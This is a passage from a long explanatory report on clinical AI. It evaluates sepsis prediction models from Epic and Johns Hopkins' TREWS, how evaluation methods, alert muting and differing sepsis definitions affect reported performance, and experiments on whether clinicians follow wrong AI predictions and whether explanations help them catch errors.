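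| Sepsis follows within 4 hours (counting scores) | 16 | 480 | 3% | 30 |
| Sepsis follows within 12 hours (counting scores) | 48 | 480 | 10% | 10 |
| Sepsis follows at any time in the stay (counting scores) | 96 | 480 | 20% | 5 |

The real figures follow the same pattern, with an NNE of 21 to 35 within 12 hours and 4 to 8 over the whole stay.

The right count depends on what the hospital wants staff to do. For a decision made once per patient, such as adding a patient to a list for closer monitoring, the count per stay is a fair guide, and a warning 20 hours ahead is useful. If an alert is meant to bring a nurse to the bedside because the patient is about to deteriorate, most of those early scores are false alarms. The NNE of 24 to 69 still overstates the number of interruptions, because hospitals seldom send a new alert for every high score.

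Sensitivity is also lower when it is counted by score rather than by stay. A stay counts as caught if any score before sepsis begins crosses the threshold, even if the score then falls back below it for two days. At thresholds that caught 60% of stays, only 25% to 44% of scores in the last four hours before onset were above the threshold.

Tuttle and colleagues found an even larger gap between per-patient and per-prediction performance. They ran the second version silently for 31,951 hospitalisations in the Tufts Medicine system between August and October 2024, of which 1,049 involved sepsis. Per patient, the AUROC was 0.86 and the PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for each true one. Per prediction, the AUROC was 0.62 and the PPV was about 4%, or 24 false alerts for each true one.

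That 0.62 is far below the 0.75 to 0.86 that Wong and colleagues obtained per prediction with a four-hour window. The Tufts model was untuned, which may explain part of the difference, but the evaluation method probably explains more. Tuttle and colleagues compared patients who had been in hospital for the same number of hours, then averaged the results over the stay. If researchers instead pool scores from all hours, a model's measured performance improves when it scores new arrivals higher than patients on their third day, because sepsis usually starts early. At Tufts, 72% of cases began within 12 hours of admission. A nurse choosing which of her current patients to check gains little from knowing that new arrivals are at higher risk.

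Tuttle and colleagues argue that counting per patient systematically overstates how well a model performs. They took each patient's highest score, from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis and from the whole stay for everyone else. Half of the patients without sepsis left within five hours, so they had little time to trigger a false alarm. The count also left out any false alarm more than eight hours before sepsis began.

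But the bias can also lower the AUROC. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, applied a neural network trained on American data to 40,132 intensive care stays in Berlin. Patients without sepsis had more hours of scores than patients with sepsis had before onset, so they had more chances to get a high score by luck. When the researchers used comparable periods for both groups, the AUROC based on each patient's highest score rose by 0.08. A hospital therefore can't correct a per-patient figure by subtracting a standard amount, because the correction depends on how long each group was observed.

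### Alert burden and silencing

Hospitals usually limit repeated alerts by having the software wait a set number of hours after each alert before sending another about the same patient. On the invented ward, an eight-hour wait would cut 480 high scores to 15 alerts, three per patient. Still, only three of the 15 would concern the patient with sepsis. Her last alert would come eight hours before onset, so staff would get no alert in the final hours, when she was most likely to show signs that a nurse could recognise.

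Do and colleagues measured how much silencing alarms helps. With a threshold that caught 80% of the periods before sepsis, their model produced 0.55 alarms an hour for each Berlin patient without sepsis and 0.74 for each patient with it. A four-hour silence cut these rates by about three quarters, to 0.14 and 0.18, but patients with sepsis still triggered only about 1.3 times as many alarms as the others. Even with the silence, a ten-bed unit with no sepsis would get about 34 alarms a day.

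Wong and colleagues simulated muting Epic's model for eight hours after an alert and likewise found that this greatly reduced the number of alerts but did not fix the low PPV. At Tufts, muting for eight hours lowered the AUROC per prediction from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. Tuttle and colleagues think that false alarms early in a stay were suppressing correct ones later. Muting would do little harm if staff watched the patient closely after the first alert, but staff who found nothing wrong and moved on would get no second prompt if the patient got worse within those hours.

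Letting staff silence alerts by hand might avoid some of this, since they know why they are dismissing an alert, but they need to know how to do it. Hijjawi and Ssentongo (2026), in *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, surveyed trainee doctors at a Pennsylvania hospital in 2022 about an alert from another vendor, Cerner. It appeared each time a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria. Doctors could pause it by signing treatment orders in a linked tool or recording why the patient needed no treatment, but nothing on the screen explained this. Of the 80 trainees who knew the alert, 45% did not know how to suppress it, and 62.5% reported alert fatigue.

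Among the 67 who found the alert or its linked tool unhelpful, 75% said it flagged patients who were not septic and 69% said it flagged patients already on treatment. A third wanted a button to indicate that treatment had started. Only 92 of 673 trainees answered the survey, and those with a grievance were probably more likely to respond, but alerts for patients already on treatment could be reduced without a better model.

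A children's alert in Qatar, also not Epic's, did worse. *Evaluation of Sepsis Algorithmic Alerts Among Hospitalized Pediatric Patients in Qatar* reports that 64 of 659 alerts (9.7%) concerned children who met the sepsis criteria. The paper calls this figure sensitivity, but it is the PPV. The alert caught 64 of the 220 cases that met the criteria, so its sensitivity was 29%. Of the 1,263 cases without an alert, 156 (12.4%) met the criteria, a slightly higher share than among those with one. The difference could be due to chance, but the counts provide no evidence that children with an alert were more likely to meet the criteria. When clinicians suspected sepsis, they were right in 12 of 35 cases, but they also missed most of the children who met the criteria.

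### When the definition of sepsis changes

Dutta and colleagues ran their locally trained model without showing clinicians its predictions, and scored the same predictions against three definitions of sepsis. The model was trained on Sepsis-3. SEP-1, which Medicare uses to judge hospitals' quality of care, requires at least two of the SIRS signs plus organ dysfunction. The CDC's Adult Sepsis Event, designed for counting cases nationally, requires organ dysfunction and sustained antibiotic treatment. The PPVs and warning times below are for the threshold that best balanced sensitivity and specificity.

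| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUROC of 0.94 or a PPV of 11.4%, but the two figures come from different definitions of sepsis. The model ranks patients best under SEP-1, but that definition counts fewer than half as many cases as Sepsis-3, so more of the alerts are false. Warning times differ partly because the definitions place the onset of sepsis at different times. Half of the Adult Sepsis Events began within 1.7 hours of arrival, compared with 4.1 hours for Sepsis-3, so the model had less time to warn of Adult Sepsis Events.

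Even studies that cite the same definition of sepsis may apply it differently. Wong and colleagues measured organ dysfunction with the full SOFA score, while Tuttle and colleagues used a shorter version, qSOFA. Small differences between their results therefore mean little. A hospital comparing two products needs to test both on the same patients with the same definition, preferably the one that best matches the cases it wants staff to treat.

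An alert was not enough to justify treatment by itself under any of the three definitions. The PPV at Mass General Brigham never exceeded 50%, even at very high scores that few patients reached. The model was also rather poorly calibrated, so a score of 60 did not mean a 60% risk. It had a positive net benefit only when clinicians were willing to act at a low risk, where a false alarm does little harm. The model is therefore suitable for prompting a quick check of the patient, but not for starting antibiotics without one.

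### Testing a model while staff are using it

The alerts in the four-system study were live, so they may have prompted some of the orders that made a patient count as septic, as in Houston. This could also bias the comparison with the first version, which ran silently and so could not prompt orders.

Wong and colleagues reply that the rate of sepsis at each site did not change after the switch. This is reassuring about the switch, but all four sites had already used the first version's alerts, so the earlier rates do not show how often doctors would have diagnosed sepsis without alerts. The silent tests at Tufts and Mass General Brigham are better evidence. Staff there saw no scores, so the model could not influence their orders, and the AUROCs per stay were 0.86 and 0.89, within the range at the four live sites. Live alerts are therefore unlikely to explain most of the second version's good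 ranking, though they may have raised the PPV at some sites.

None of the three studies of the second version measured whether its alerts led to earlier treatment or fewer deaths. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions side by side without showing clinicians the alerts, but the four health systems already depended on the alerts for patient care and could not turn them off.

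## Do clinicians notice when a prediction is wrong?

Most alerts from both Epic sepsis models are false, so hospitals that use them depend on doctors and nurses to decide which ones to ignore. One proposal is to help them by showing why the model made its prediction. The US Food and Drug Administration has asked developers to make the logic of medical AI as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Researchers have tested whether explanations help by deliberately giving clinicians wrong predictions, some with explanations and some without. Clinicians followed many of the wrong predictions, and explanations rarely helped them notice the errors.

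### Heat maps over biased predictions

In a randomised experiment published in JAMA in December 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Participants read nine written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs can no longer exchange oxygen and carbon dioxide properly. Each case included the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. Participants judged how likely the patient was to have each of three conditions: pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lasting lung disease that smoking often causes. A patient could have more than one.

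The first two cases came without a prediction, to measure participants' unaided accuracy. The next six came with a model's estimates, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague, according to The Hospitalist. A standard model produced the estimates for three of the six cases, and a biased model produced those for the other three. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw a heat map, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray that most influenced the model.

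University of Michigan's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, the trial's registration, describes three biased models. Each participant saw one of them. The heart failure model always gave a high likelihood of heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more. The pneumonia model always gave a high likelihood of pneumonia if the patient was 80 or over, and the COPD model always gave a high likelihood of COPD if the researchers had applied a certain filter to the X-ray. Each model's estimates for the other two diagnoses were standard. Faults like these can arise by accident, because a model may learn that a disease is associated with age or weight and then base its prediction on signs of age or weight in the X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

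The heat maps made the faults visible. According to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the team had actually trained the pneumonia model to predict age. Its maps highlighted the collarbones, ribs and spine, where thin bone reveals age, but not the lungs. A co-author explained in Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) that the heart failure model's maps highlighted body fat. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had expected participants to notice the faults.

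| What participants saw | Accuracy | Change from unaided accuracy, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No prediction | 73.0% | |
| Standard prediction | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard prediction and heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased prediction | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased prediction and heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased predictions mainly lowered specificity, meaning that participants more often diagnosed diseases the patients did not have. The biased models reported a disease too often, so this was the only kind of error they could encourage. The experiment therefore tested whether clinicians follow false alarms, but not how they respond when a model misses a disease.

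Heat maps improved clinicians' accuracy with the biased models by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The study is too small to show whether heat maps slightly reduce accuracy or recover almost two thirds of the 11.3 points lost with the biased predictions. Heat maps are unlikely to recover the full loss, since even a gain of 7.2 points would leave clinicians about 4 points below their unaided accuracy.

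Participants may not have known how to interpret the maps. Two thirds of them were unaware that a patient's demographics could bias an AI model, according to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Specialists might have understood the maps better than these participants, who were the clinicians who decide on treatment, but specialists do not seem to gain much from such maps either. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study of 35 neurosurgeons whose accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's prediction, and to 88.5% when a heat map was added. The heat map led them to change some decisions, and 31% of those changes were for the worse.

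### The dispute over after-the-fact explanations

Two years before the Michigan result, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* (2021) that existing methods of explaining a model's predictions were unlikely to build justified trust or reduce bias when a doctor is deciding about one patient. They describe how these methods fail and how the failures can mislead the doctor. A heat map, for instance, shows which part of an image influenced the prediction, but not what in that part influenced it. If the map highlights the lower left lung, the prediction may be based on infected tissue there or on a drainage tube that doctors insert mainly in very sick patients, and the map would look the same in both cases.

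Boris Babic and colleagues made a related argument in *Science* the same year. They argued that a separate explanation of an opaque model gives people the false impression that they understand it better, because the opaque calculation still produces the prediction. They call this "ersatz understanding", according to Health Exec's *Explainable AI’s pros ‘not what they appear’*. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, dermatologists trusted the software more and felt surer of their diagnoses when it explained itself. That extra confidence is dangerous if the explanation is a poor guide to whether the prediction is right.

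Defenders of explanations reply that explanations work when they make a prediction easier to check. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) proposes that people decide whether to follow a computer partly by weighing the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. When the researchers made a task harder to do without an explanation, participants used the explanations and followed fewer wrong predictions. Participants used explanations less and followed more wrong predictions when the explanations were harder to understand. A cash bonus for doing the task properly also reduced over-reliance.

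The Michigan result fits both positions. To check whether a patient has pneumonia, a doctor has to read the X-ray and the laboratory results, and a heat map saves her none of that work. The map could have quickly shown her that the model was relying on bones, but only if she knew how to read it and knew that models take such shortcuts. A better test of the reply would use an explanation that any doctor can follow, such as a few plain English sentences.

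### Written explanations of skin images

Xu, Hu and colleagues, including Ghassemi, reported such a test in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (2025), which Nature Medicine published in August 2026. In one experiment, 623 members of the public judged whether each of 12 skin photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. A model's prediction was right for 10 of the photographs and wrong for 2. Some participants saw only the prediction and the model's confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images.

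Participants got 69.7% of the images right on their own and 75.8% with help. The table shows how much each format changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

| What participants saw | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made people follow the model more often, whether the model was right or wrong. It still gave the largest average gain, 7.7 points, because the model was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same but the model were less accurate, the advantage would shrink, and a prediction without an explanation would do better if the model were right less than about 58% of the time.

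Readers could easily check the explanations, but doing so did not reveal the errors. GPT-4V wrote reasons to support whatever a separate image model had predicted. When that model mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, GPT-4V wrote that one half of the mole did not match the other. A reader could look at the photograph, see that this was roughly true, and become more confident in the wrong answer. An explanation can expose an error only if the details a reader checks differ between right and wrong predictions.

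The researchers gave 153 primary care physicians a harder task, typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images. Without help, their first answer was right 11.5% of the time, and predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Predictions alone helped most (25.8 points) and those with written explanations least (17.7), though the difference could be due to chance. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that experienced physicians can resist the AI's errors.

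That conclusion is too strong. A physician who would have misdiagnosed an image anyway loses no accuracy by adopting the model's wrong answer, and the physicians' accuracy was only 11.5% to begin with, so it could not fall much. They also often failed to follow correct advice. The model was right in about 79% of cases, but with its help the physicians' first answer was right in only about 33%, and one of their three answers was right in about 60%. They may have resisted some wrong predictions because they were reluctant to follow any prediction.

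To separate expertise from the difficulty of the task, Xu and colleagues also tested 320 medical students on the same images. They classed participants as "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the model was right, and found more of them among the students. But this measure can class participants as deferential when they simply don't know the answers. Each participant saw two or three wrong predictions. Someone who ignored the model and got 11.5% of images right would have roughly a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong, and would then count as deferential.

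Written explanations did help the physicians judge their own answers. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 among those who read them, compared with 0.08 without AI. A doctor who can tell when she might be wrong can ask a colleague, so explanations may be useful even if they don't improve the diagnosis.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases from a New England Journal of Medicine quiz, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked without AI. The others received GPT-4's answer in one of three formats: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or step-by-step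 reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

| Format | Radiologists | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over control group, in points | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 24 | 75% | 5.0 (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five | 30 | 65% for the first answer | 2.5 (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 12.2 | 91–94% | 30% |

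The figures are ranges because the researchers counted cases with correct and incorrect explanations separately. Following the list's advice means choosing its first diagnosis.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the AI's errors, but it did so only in comparison with the list of five, which may have discouraged radiologists from considering anything not on it. Radiologists who read the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those given a single answer. They did better than that group because they followed more of the right advice and because GPT-4 gave them right advice more often.

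GPT-4's accuracy differed between formats, so the researchers repeated the comparison using only the cases in which its diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format. In these cases, radiologists' accuracy was 90% with the single answer, 96% with the list and 94% with the reasoning, and the reasoning no longer had a significant benefit. The researchers point out that this check leaves out the cases where AI made the most difference. A statistical adjustment that used all the cases still favoured the reasoning. The experiment is therefore fair evidence that radiologists accept good advice more often when they see the reasoning, but weak evidence that the reasoning helps them reject bad advice.

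### A risk tool for kidney and maternity patients

These experiments all concerned diagnosis. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool that estimates risk, which is closer to what hospitals run on their wards. The tool predicts death within a year for patients on long-term dialysis (AUROC 0.90) and birth before 37 weeks for women pregnant with twins or more (AUROC 0.74).

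The screen shows how the patient's risk has changed from visit to visit, which measurements contributed most, and how the patient compares with others. It also shows a summary written by a language model. The tool is a neural network that assigns an importance score to each measurement. Zhu and colleagues call it interpretable, but a doctor can't recalculate or correct its risk estimate as she could with the additive pneumonia model.

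The 16 participants worked in nephrology (13) or obstetrics (3) in China and ranged from students to chief physicians. Each assessed five real cases with the tool and five without it. The researchers deliberately included cases that the model got wrong and warned participants that it could make mistakes. With the tool, participants reported less mental effort and more confidence, but their accuracy was about the same. The added confidence is a bad sign, because the tool was meant to help doctors decide when to trust it.

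Senior clinicians took slightly longer with the tool and explored the underlying data more, looking for flaws in its reasoning. Junior clinicians explored less and used its output to organise their own analysis, which the researchers see as support for beginners. But the juniors also questioned the tool less, so they may have been more exposed to its errors, although clicking less does not prove that they accepted more wrong predictions. With so few participants, one or two unusually curious seniors could account for much of the difference.

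### Training and timing

If explanations don't reliably expose errors, hospitals could train staff to look for errors themselves. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations for a randomly chosen half of the physicians.

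Blinded reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning. Scores averaged 84.9% for physicians given error-free advice and 73.3% for those given flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice also lowered the share of cases in which the physician's top diagnosis was right, from 90.5% to 76.1%. The flawed-advice group received advice with errors in only three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the other three, the adjusted difference in reasoning scores on the cases with errors was about 28 points.

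The trial shows that a 20-hour course is not enough protection against flawed advice. It doesn't show whether the course helps, because there was no untrained group, which might have done even worse. There was also no group that worked without AI. Physicians in the flawed-advice group got bad advice instead of good advice on three cases, so the 14-point difference combines the effect of receiving bad advice with the effect of losing good advice.

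Another option is to change when clinicians see a prediction. Xu and colleagues had half of their participants commit to a diagnosis before seeing the prediction. Among physicians who received written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 points higher when the AI's answer came first. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports the resulting suggestion that software should ask users for a diagnosis before offering its own. However, final accuracy was about the same in either order, and the measure of deference has the flaw described above. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which suggestions improved diagnosis when they came before doctors had formed a view, but did little afterwards. Asking doctors to commit first may therefore protect them from bad advice by making them less receptive to advice in general.

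At a scheduled check, a ward nurse could record her own view of a patient before opening the risk score. She can't do that with an alert, which is meant to reach staff who are not yet worried.

Some designs make users stop and think before they accept a prediction. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (Bjelogrlic, Espinhal Amaro and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which these designs reduced over-reliance but made the software less pleasant to use. It also cites controlled studies of AI second opinions in which clinicians rejected good advice more often than they accepted bad advice. In such a setting, making staff hesitate could do more harm than good.

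### Learning from patients' outcomes

Clinicians might also learn from experience which predictions to distrust. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments. Each physician saw 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI system had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and, after each decision, learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were worthless because both groups responded identically.

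In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Physicians treated 89% of the patients labelled highly sensitive and only 56% of the others. The low-sensitivity group would have had about five fewer recoveries among its 30 patients because of the label alone. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50. They gave it 69.5 for patients labelled highly sensitive and 51 for the others.

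In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so it had no effect. Physicians still rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for highly sensitive patients and 47.2 for the others. The table applies the 70% recovery rate to the average number of patients the physicians treated.

| AI label | Treated | Recovered after treatment | Untreated | Recovered without treatment |
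|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly sensitive | 23 | 16 | 7 | 5 |
| Low sensitivity | 11 | 8 | 19 | 13 |

A physician who remembers mainly the patients who recovered after treatment will recall 16 in the highly sensitive group and 8 in the other, so the label will seem right. She has to compare recovery rates, 16 out of 23 with 8 out of 11, to see that the label is wrong, and compare both with the rates in untreated patients to see that the drug is useless. Because she followed the label, she has few untreated patients in the highly sensitive group for that comparison.

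Physicians who rated the AI as more reliable did not follow its labels more closely, which is another reason not to use surveys of trust to measure behaviour. It is also unclear whether the physicians were influenced because the labels came from an AI. No group received the same labels from a human expert, and the researchers had found a similar pattern among members of the public in an earlier version that did not present the labels as coming from AI. The physicians knew nothing else about the disease or how the system had been tested, so it was reasonable to follow the labels at first. Their final ratings are harder to defend, because by then they had seen enough patient outcomes to judge for themselves.

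### Finding the fault before clinicians see it

A hospital can also look for faults before any clinician sees a prediction. The biased pneumonia model in the Michigan experiment reported pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over, so its specificity in that age group was zero. A hospital that calculated specificity by age on a few hundred past patients would have found the problem without a heat map. Jabbour also recommends careful validation before deployment.

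Explanations may be more useful at this stage. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, which covers a talk by Ghassemi, developers can and should use them to audit and monitor AI systems. A doctor with a breathless patient has one heat map and no time to question it, but an auditor can look at 200, notice that most of them highlight bones, and ask why. Counting errors by patient group can miss a fault like the COPD model's, which depended on an image filter. Nobody would think to list the filter alongside age and sex, but heat maps might give an auditor the first hint of the problem.

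### From written cases to the ward

All the new experiments in this section used written cases, photographs or simulated patients, and most asked for a diagnosis. Participants had no patient to examine, no colleague to ask and nothing to lose by being wrong. The results may exaggerate over-reliance, because staff on a ward can also use bedside findings to catch errors, and the bonus experiment suggests that people check more when more is at stake. But the results may also understate it. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on the quality of health care, notes that people rely on automation too much particularly when they are short of time or have a heavy workload, and both are common on wards.

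Errors in a risk score are also harder to recognise than errors in a diagnosis. A doctor who doubts a diagnosis of pneumonia can look at the X-ray again. But if a score puts a patient's risk of sepsis at 14%, she can't find out whether the correct figure was 5% by examining the patient or by following what happens to him. The Vinas experiments suggest that physicians have trouble learning from outcomes even when they see them immediately and for 60 similar patients. A ward nurse learns her patients' outcomes days later, if at all, and treatment may have changed them by then.

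An explanation might still save staff work on some ward alerts. If the software shows that a sepsis score rose because a doctor ordered antibiotics, the doctor can see immediately that the alert tells her nothing new. The argument that explanations help by making predictions easier to check is most convincing in cases like this, though none of these experiments tested one. An explanation that only made staff more willing to believe the alert would be harmful, because most of the patients whom Epic's second model flags do not have sepsis. In the skin experiment, by contrast, written explanations raised the public's average accuracy because five out of six predictions were right.

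Frequent false alarms probably lead staff to ignore alerts, so the over-reliance seen with mostly accurate advice may not extend to alerts. Staff may, however, rely too much on the absence of an alert. AHRQ warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it is usually right, and in the invented hospital with 1,000 inpatients, 98% of the patients without an alert did not have sepsis. A nurse who had learned this from experience would be less likely to notice the few patients with sepsis whom the model missed. None of the experiments tested this, because their software always gave a prediction when it was in use.

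## The Johns Hopkins sepsis alert: how staff came to trust a score, or did not

For two years, five Johns Hopkins hospitals in and around Maryland and Washington, D.C., recorded how doctors responded to a live sepsis alert that they were free to ignore. Unlike the experiments with deliberately wrong predictions, these records come from the care of real patients. Doctors responded to most of the alerts, and in more than half of those responses they disagreed with the alert. Patients whose alerts doctors confirmed quickly were less likely to die, but that does not prove that the alert saved them.

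### How the alert works

*Evaluating Adoption, Impact, and Factors Driving Adoption for TREWS* (Henry, Adams and colleagues, 2021) describes the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), which a Johns Hopkins team built. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in 2022. TREWS estimates a patient's risk of sepsis from vital signs, laboratory results, clinical notes, medical history and medications other than antibiotics. An antibiotic order therefore cannot raise the score directly, although it could in Epic's first model.

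When TREWS flags a patient, an icon appears in the doctor's patient list, with no pop-up or pager message. The doctor can carry on working without responding. If she clicks the icon, she sees the estimated risks of sepsis and death, the measurements behind the alert, and which sepsis treatments the patient has had. The page prompts her to enter whether she thinks the patient has sepsis, and she can confirm the alert, dismiss it, or pause it until she knows more. Nurses can check an alert first and pass it on to a doctor if they see signs of infection or confusion.

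Stars on the page mark the measurements that contributed most to the estimated risk. The software chooses these measurements by replacing each value with the population average and recalculating the risk. If replacing a patient's high lactate with an average one would cut the risk from 30% to 12%, but replacing his pulse would cut it only to 29%, lactate would get a star and pulse probably would not.

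The team introduced the system gradually. At each hospital it set the alert threshold to catch 80% of past sepsis cases, then met staff to explain the tool and recruit clinicians who would champion it. Meanwhile the alert ran in the background so that the team could see how many alerts each unit would get. The team then piloted the alert with some of the staff before the full launch. At one community hospital, clinicians' feedback led the team to hold back each alert until the patient showed some sign of organ dysfunction. This delayed some warnings but gave doctors something they could verify at the bedside.

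### Which alerts doctors accepted

Between April 2018 and March 2020, TREWS screened 469,419 hospital visits and flagged 31,591 of them, or about 13 a day at each hospital. It flagged 8,033 of the 9,805 visits that involved sepsis, a sensitivity of 82%. About a quarter of the flagged patients had sepsis. At Michigan, Epic's first model had a sensitivity of 33%, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, though the patients and the definition of sepsis were different.

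Doctors (here including nurse practitioners and physician assistants) entered a judgement for 89% of flagged patients, within an hour for 53% and within three hours for 73%. The 89% is a generous measure because it counts every response, however late. Earlier studies of alerts typically found response rates between 6% and 45%. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a 2026 paper, reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of Epic's sepsis alerts in 2023.

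A response rate does not show whether doctors accepted the right alerts. Henry and colleagues also applied sepsis criteria to the patients' records afterwards and reported how many patients met them. Most of the figures in the table below come from subtracting one of their counts from another.

| Doctor's response to the alert | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 5,388 | 5,256 | 10,644 |
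| Dismissed | 2,215 | 15,384 | 17,599 |
| None entered | 430 | 2,918 | 3,348 |
| Total | 8,033 | 23,558 | 31,591 |

Doctors confirmed 71% of the alerts they evaluated for patients with sepsis and 25% of those for patients without it, so their judgments were clearly better than chance. Half of the patients whose alerts they confirmed had sepsis, compared with a quarter of all flagged patients. But one in eight of the patients whose alerts they dismissed also had sepsis, so it was not safe to stop monitoring a patient just because a doctor had dismissed the alert.

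Many of the 5,256 confirmed alerts for patients without sepsis may not be cases of over-reliance. A doctor can reasonably suspect sepsis and turn out to be wrong, and early antibiotics may have stopped some infections before they met the criteria for sepsis. The 2,215 dismissals probably undercount under-reliance because, as with Sepsis-3, a patient whose infection no doctor suspected would not count as septic. The researchers did not measure unnecessary antibiotic use and left that to later work.

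The researchers examined which correct alerts doctors dismissed. They studied 2,463 patients with sepsis who had no antibiotic order before the alert, whose doctors responded to it within three hours, and who later received a substantial course of antibiotics. Doctors dismissed 712 of these alerts (29%). After adjustment for the other factors, they were 46% more likely to dismiss an alert if the patient's overall illness was more severe than the median, and 28% more likely if the patient had at most one of three common signs: raised lactate, an abnormal temperature and an abnormal white cell count. Dismissals were also about 20% more likely in the evening and overnight.

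Doctors therefore tended to reject the alerts they most needed. They hardly need software to suspect sepsis in a patient with a fever and high lactate, but they might need it when the patient has another serious illness and few typical signs.

Emergency doctors were about half as likely as ward doctors to dismiss a correct alert. Doctors who had responded to another alert in the past 30 days were a third less likely to dismiss a correct one than those who had not. They may have learned from experience that the alerts were often right, but doctors who already liked the tool would also have used it more. The data can't separate the two explanations. Alert fatigue had a small effect, with doctors 6% less likely to respond within three hours when their unit had received many alerts the day before.

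### Did quick confirmation save lives?

The study of deaths, which Roy Adams and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in 2022, covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at the same five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a 2026 review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose alert a doctor confirmed within three hours (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1), a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4 to 27.0). These figures imply adjusted death rates of about 14.3% with quick confirmation and 17.6% without it, or one fewer death for every 30 patients.

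All of these patients had an alert. The study compared patients whose doctors quickly agreed that they had sepsis with patients whose doctors disagreed, responded late or did not respond. At best, this comparison measures the benefit of recognising sepsis early. Even if that benefit is real, the alert can have helped only the patients whose sepsis doctors would otherwise have recognised later.

Doctors also did not respond to alerts at random. They more often dismissed alerts for sicker patients, so it matters that Adams and colleagues adjusted for patients' symptoms and severity of illness. But adjustment can account only for recorded differences. The invented example below has 2,000 patients with the same recorded severity. Half have straightforward sepsis, and 10% of them die. The other half have a second problem that hides the sepsis and is not reflected in the severity score, and 22%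 of them die. Quick confirmation of the alert does not affect survival in either group, but doctors quickly confirm 64% of the straightforward cases and only 36% of the others.

| | Confirmed within 3 hours | Not confirmed within 3 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Straightforward sepsis | 640 patients, 64 deaths | 360 patients, 36 deaths |
| Hidden second problem | 360 patients, 79 deaths | 640 patients, 141 deaths |
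| All patients | 1,000 patients, 143 deaths (14.3%) | 1,000 patients, 177 deaths (17.7%) |

The gap in this example is almost exactly the one in the study, even though confirmation had no effect. But to produce it, the hidden difference had to more than double the risk of death and nearly halve the chance of a quick confirmation, and the researchers' measures of severity would have to miss it completely. Confounding on that scale is possible but not obviously likely. A smaller hidden difference could account for part of the gap.

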